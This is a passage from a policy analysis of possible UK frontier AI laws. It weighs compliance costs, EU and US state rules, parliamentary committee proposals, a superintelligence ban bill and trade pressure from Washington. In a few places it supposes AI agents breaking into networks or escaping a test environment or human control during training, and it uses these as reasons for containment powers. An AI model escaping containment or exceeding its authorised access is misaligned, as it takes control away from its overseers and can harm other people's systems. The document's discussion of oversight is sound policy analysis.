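or about 0.13% of turnover. These are invented numbers and probably generous ones, since leading developers already run many of the tests for their own purposes. If delaying a new model cost the company $33 million a month in revenue, six weeks of waiting would cost as much as a year of compliance staff.

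A training-data summary can be expensive to publish even if it takes little staff time to write, because copyright owners could use the details in court. Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four passed. If small research teams can write an adequate summary, the leading companies certainly can too. They may have hesitated because of the legal risk. AIAL found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the EU's template calls for them.

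### The extra work of a British law

A company that sells its models in the EU and California already does most of what a similar British law would require. CSIS finds that the existing frameworks are broadly similar but differ in definitions and scope, so most of the extra work would be in handling those differences. The table is based on the assumption that Britain would take each duty from EU or US state law.

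| Duty | What the company already has | Extra work for Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published Californian framework and a fuller one for the AI Office | A legal check and minor additions |
| Risk assessment | Test results for its EU model report | Little, unless Britain added a new risk |
| Report on each new model | A public Californian report and a confidential EU one | Possibly a third version |
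| Incident reports | Staff and procedures for several deadlines | Another definition, deadline and recipient |
| Independent audit | Outside evaluators under the EU Code; an Illinois audit from 2028 | Little, if Britain accepted the same audit |

Incident reporting would probably cause the most trouble. Lawyers could spend days deciding whether an event like the Hugging Face attack was reportable in each place, while the engineers they needed to question were still trying to contain it. Britain could avoid much of this by accepting a copy of the report the company sent to the AI Office.

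A company that had done less compliance work elsewhere would save less. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, so it may not have documents in the Code's format to reuse. A start-up with a model above the EU's compute threshold but little revenue would have fewer documents from California to reuse, and the cost of another set of lawyers would be a greater burden for it.

If Britain made developers wait for official approval before releasing a model, they could not meet that requirement by reusing their foreign paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that Europe has no pre-release check and that the American review is voluntary. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but the AI Act doesn't make every developer wait for permission.

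The size of the British market makes this more important. Suppose the company earns 4% of its $40 billion turnover in Britain, or $1.6 billion a year. It would hardly give up that revenue to avoid $5 million of extra compliance work. But if the new model adds 1% to its British revenue, or $16 million a year, launching there a month late costs the company only about $1.3 million. A developer facing a slow British approval process would therefore probably stay in the country, sell its older models and release the new one there later.

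## What kinds of law could the UK pass?

Parliament could keep testing voluntary, give AISI a legal right to examine models, or require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It could also create a regulator, with or without the power to stop dangerous development. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for an AI act and a new regulator, but by 4 December the government had promised neither.

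### Voluntary testing and an unused power

The lightest option is to carry on as now. Developers would keep giving AISI their models by agreement, and officials could use the cyber security bill's AI clause to investigate after someone lost control of an agent. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supported the 2023 white paper's reliance on existing regulators, and Labour has in practice stayed close to that approach. Its main attraction is flexibility, because AISI can start work on a new test as soon as it spots a danger, whereas an act can take more than a year to pass and is hard to amend.

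However, AISI can lose access, as it did in September 2026. In May 2024 the Commons science committee was already worried by reports that AISI could not get some of the models that companies had agreed at Bletchley to share, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked ministers to say what would make them legislate, such as a certain level of model performance or training compute. If ministers had published such a trigger, they would have had to explain why the Hugging Face attack didn't meet it.

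Diplomacy restored AISI's access after September's dispute, and a British law could not have made Anthropic defy the White House. Defenders of the voluntary system can cite that case, but it doesn't show that the system would work when a company refuses a test for its own reasons.

Ministers already have one relevant power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Ministers had not used this power by mid-October. It might support rules for a chatbot that produces child abuse images. It would be harder to apply to loss of control, because an AI agent that breaks into a network may not generate any illegal content, and courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the act that authorises them.

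### A legal right of access for AISI

A short bill could establish AISI in law and require developers to let it test their models. Peter Kyle planned something like this in 2024, and Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the institute in 2026. Such a bill would fix the most visible weakness of the present system while keeping the people who already run the tests.

Supporters disagree about whether AISI should also enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written after talks with companies, academics and campaigners, recommended making AISI independent but not a regulator. It compared this arrangement to health data, where the National Data Guardian gives guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. ControlAI wanted AISI to become an independent regulator with authority to enforce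 safety standards.

ControlAI's version would avoid the need to create a second body. But developers who consult AISI because it cannot punish them could lose confidence in it. The Tony Blair Institute's version seems better for that reason, provided that someone else has the power to act on what AISI finds.

Without such a power, access is much less useful, because a developer could still release a model that AISI had found dangerous. Ministers might use the vendor powers proposed in the cyber security bill to make an electricity company stop using the model, but that would not stop a member of the public from asking it how to make a pathogen.

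The act itself would also need to provide for independence. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent and never did.

### A disclosure law like California's

The Tony Blair Institute's paper also described a narrow frontier bill that resembles the law California passed a year later. Well-resourced developers would have binding duties to manage risks and report on them, building on their Seoul commitments, and smaller developers would at first be exempt. Parliament would let regulators or expert bodies set thresholds and testing methods, so that they could update these as models changed, whereas in California only the legislature can change the threshold. MPs would therefore have less say over the details, which is already a complaint about the AI clause.

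Britain could gain from copying California's law, even though it can already read the reports that companies publish under it. Large developers also send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and a British act could require them to send AISI the same document. It could also define incidents more broadly, so that a company had to report any unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. And Britain has no control over how long California's rules last, since several bills in Congress would override them.

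Some developers say they want binding rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety regulation, with independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the largest companies. TechRadar notes that OpenAI has a self-interest in such regulation, because a rich company can afford expensive testing more easily than its challengers. A revenue threshold would mostly solve this problem by exempting the challengers. However, developers who support binding rules in principle may not support a particular bill. Dario Amodei's November essay asked for stronger rules than Anthropic's own draft bill contained.

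### What *Guardrails for growth* proposes

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the most detailed British plan for a frontier AI regulator. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The committee's inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to stay quiet, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The companies said they would not release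 unsafe models, but they set different safety thresholds, and each judged for itself whether it had met its own.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

A company training a model designated as high-risk under the new system would have to back up its safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Before deployment, it would also need an independently scrutinised safety assessment. If it later gave the model a significant new ability, such as controlling a user's computer, it would have to assess the model again. The regulator could pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the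 company could not control.

The power to pause training goes further than anything in the American state laws. The EU Code can also require a company to stop, but the company makes that decision itself. How much the British system would delay releases depends on whether the bill makes every developer wait for the regulator's answer or has the regulator intervene only when it sees a problem.

The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table matches each with the nearest EU or US state rule.

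| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule | Nearest US state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Code names four risks to examine, but companies set their own limits | Laws define catastrophic risk, but companies set their own thresholds |
| Statutory access to models | AI Office can demand access | None for government testers |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
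| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Risk duties during development, but doubtful for some internal models | Frameworks must cover internal use; no common containment standard |
| Safety evidence before release | Full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office | Published summary of the company's assessments |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code; no clear duty for near misses | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from January 2027; near misses not covered |
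| Power to stop | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None in the frontier laws |
| Irreversible release | Full duties for open-weight models with systemic risk, but no extra test | Same duties as for other models |
| Liability and redress | New product liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Ordinary negligence and product liability law |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff and contractors in any role | California mainly protects safety staff |

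Britain could fill several of these gaps by copying New York's short reporting deadline, Illinois's yearly audits, and the EU's rules on model access and its power to withdraw a model. It would need to write its own rule on near misses, which the committee also wants companies to report.

The first gap is the hardest because no legislature has said how much risk from a frontier model is too much. Britain's safety regulator has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant. Engineers can estimate that risk from decades of records of equipment failures, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. Ministers could instead start with a limit on capability, for example by prohibiting general access to a model if novices using it did much better at dangerous laboratory tasks than novices using a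 search engine.

Open-weight release is nearly as difficult to legislate for, because it can't be reversed. The committee is worried about open-weight models from Chinese developers, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once people have copied them. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that open release had so far benefited research and that any restriction would need strong evidence. As a compromise, the law could let outside evaluators try to remove a model's safeguards before its developer publishes the weights. If they succeeded cheaply, the developer would have to show that the model was also acceptable without safeguards.

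The committee also makes an economic case for the bill, arguing that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The bottom would give roughly £120 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the growth depends on regulation, so the economic argument for the bill is weaker than the safety argument.

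### The human rights committee's wider bill

Two months earlier, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had proposed a much broader law. The committee of MPs and peers was concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It found that large developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these organisations often know less about the risks than the developers do.

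*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. The proposed law would require everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those whose role or system posed more danger. It would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details. A single statutory body would write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

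The human rights committee's law is closer to the whole of the EU's AI Act than to its chapter on general-purpose models. If a council used a biased system to decide who received housing, that law could apply however little compute the developer had used. The business committee's bill would probably not apply unless the system counted as high-risk.

Lawyers at Brabners doubt that one regulator could understand every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might impose the same approach on healthcare and legal services, which use AI very differently. The committee's answer is partly that low-risk systems would have fewer duties. Existing regulators also have shortages. The Tony Blair Institute noted that in 2024 the government had given them £10 million to build AI expertise, compared with £400 million for AISI up to 2030.

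A frontier regulator that left hospitals and banks to their existing regulators would avoid much of this difficulty and fit Labour's manifesto better. It would also leave most of the human rights committee's concerns for another law. Lord Holmes's private member's bill, first introduced in 2023, proposed a middle course, an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

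The Ada Lovelace Institute has long favoured stronger statutory oversight. Its 2023 report *Safe before sale* drew lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. A similar system for AI would put the burden of proof on developers. But a drug has a defined use and a clinical trial can measure its effects, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and may gain abilities after release when someone connects it to new tools. Approval would therefore have to cover specific dangers, and major changes would have to trigger new tests.

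### Pausing or prohibiting development

Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has separately introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. The bill would also allow the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", and require it to seek an international coalition for a global ban, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

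TechRadar reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a prohibition. They argue that if a system might escape human control during training, a regulator that waits for its release or for an incident report could act too late.

Sobel's definition could be too broad, though. A model that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software can already do serious damage if misused, although nobody would call it superintelligent. A ban under this definition might cover models that British organisations use to repair their own systems. Supporters could narrow the definition by also requiring the system to surpass human abilities across most fields. Officials would then need a way to recognise such a system before it existed, which is presumably why the bill would let them restrict precursors.

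A prohibition would also be limited to the UK. Its domestic effect would be small while companies train nearly all of the leading models elsewhere, though supporters can answer that it would make Britain's request for a global ban more credible.

The business committee's power to pause a particular project is easier to defend. If an agent escaped its test environment in a London laboratory and the training run continued, the regulator could stop the run until the company had repaired the containment. The company would lose some time, but ministers wouldn't have to decide whether superintelligence was possible or what counted as an example of it.

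A backbencher's bill is unlikely to create either power. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes Sobel's bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI. Its second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq expected the bill to make little progress because private members' bills rarely become law and this one lacked government backing.

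### Foreign developers and pressure from Washington

Whichever option ministers chose, most of the companies covered would be foreign. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. The UK could therefore enforce an order to pause training at Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but hardly at a data centre in Texas.

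Parliament could instead impose duties on any company that supplies a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market. An American company that wanted British subscribers would have to give AISI access and report incidents wherever they occurred. It would have little reason to leave the market over paperwork it already prepares for other markets. This approach fails mainly with open-weight models, whose developers may sell nothing in Britain. A regulator could still ban British cloud companies from hosting a dangerous open-weight model, although people could run smaller ones on their own machines.

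Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thinks Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, according to The Week. More training in Britain would give a regulator another source of leverage, because more of developers' work would fall within its reach. But the expansion would take years, and developers might choose another country if they disliked the rules.

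Trade is the other constraint. In September 2025 the UK and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They promised cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart and support for AI policies that favour innovation. The United States suspended the deal three months later during a wider trade dispute. Its complaints included food standards and the UK's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, most of them American.

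The same argument could easily arise over frontier AI rules, although they did not cause that dispute. In August 2025 Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A British law for a handful of developers would apply almost entirely to American companies, even if its wording were neutral. Ministers had already delayed their AI bill in early 2025, partly to stay aligned with Washington.

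The risk of American objections would vary with the kind of law. If the UK required safety frameworks and incident reports, American negotiators would struggle to call this an attack on American business, since California and New York require both. They could more easily object to a British regulator with the power to hold back an American model or demand its source code. Accepting American audits and test results would give them less to object to, as would a threshold based on capability or compute, which would also cover Chinese models.

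American pressure doesn't always succeed. Britain kept its digital services tax when it agreed a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. But the tax raises money every year, whereas a safety law's benefits are harder to see, so ministers may be less willing to risk tariffs for a safety law.

### What the government has said

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. Three days later, Ludlam and colleagues described it as still to come. The reply to the business committee is due in mid-January 2027, by the usual two-month convention.

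Ministers' public statements suggest that they agree more with the account of the problem than with the proposed solution. Narayan said in October that a major cyber attack like the one on Australia's health system was "likely, if not inevitable", ITPro reports. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. His guardrails cover two of the committee's ten gaps, incident reports and independent checks, but he proposed them for an international agreement, not a British frontier AI bill.

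The business committee had warned twelve days earlier that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, SCL reports. It wants ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, with named ministers and milestones, and to consider a treaty. If ministers waited for the Manchester summit in November 2027 before introducing a bill, developers would probably have no new British duties until 2028 at the earliest.
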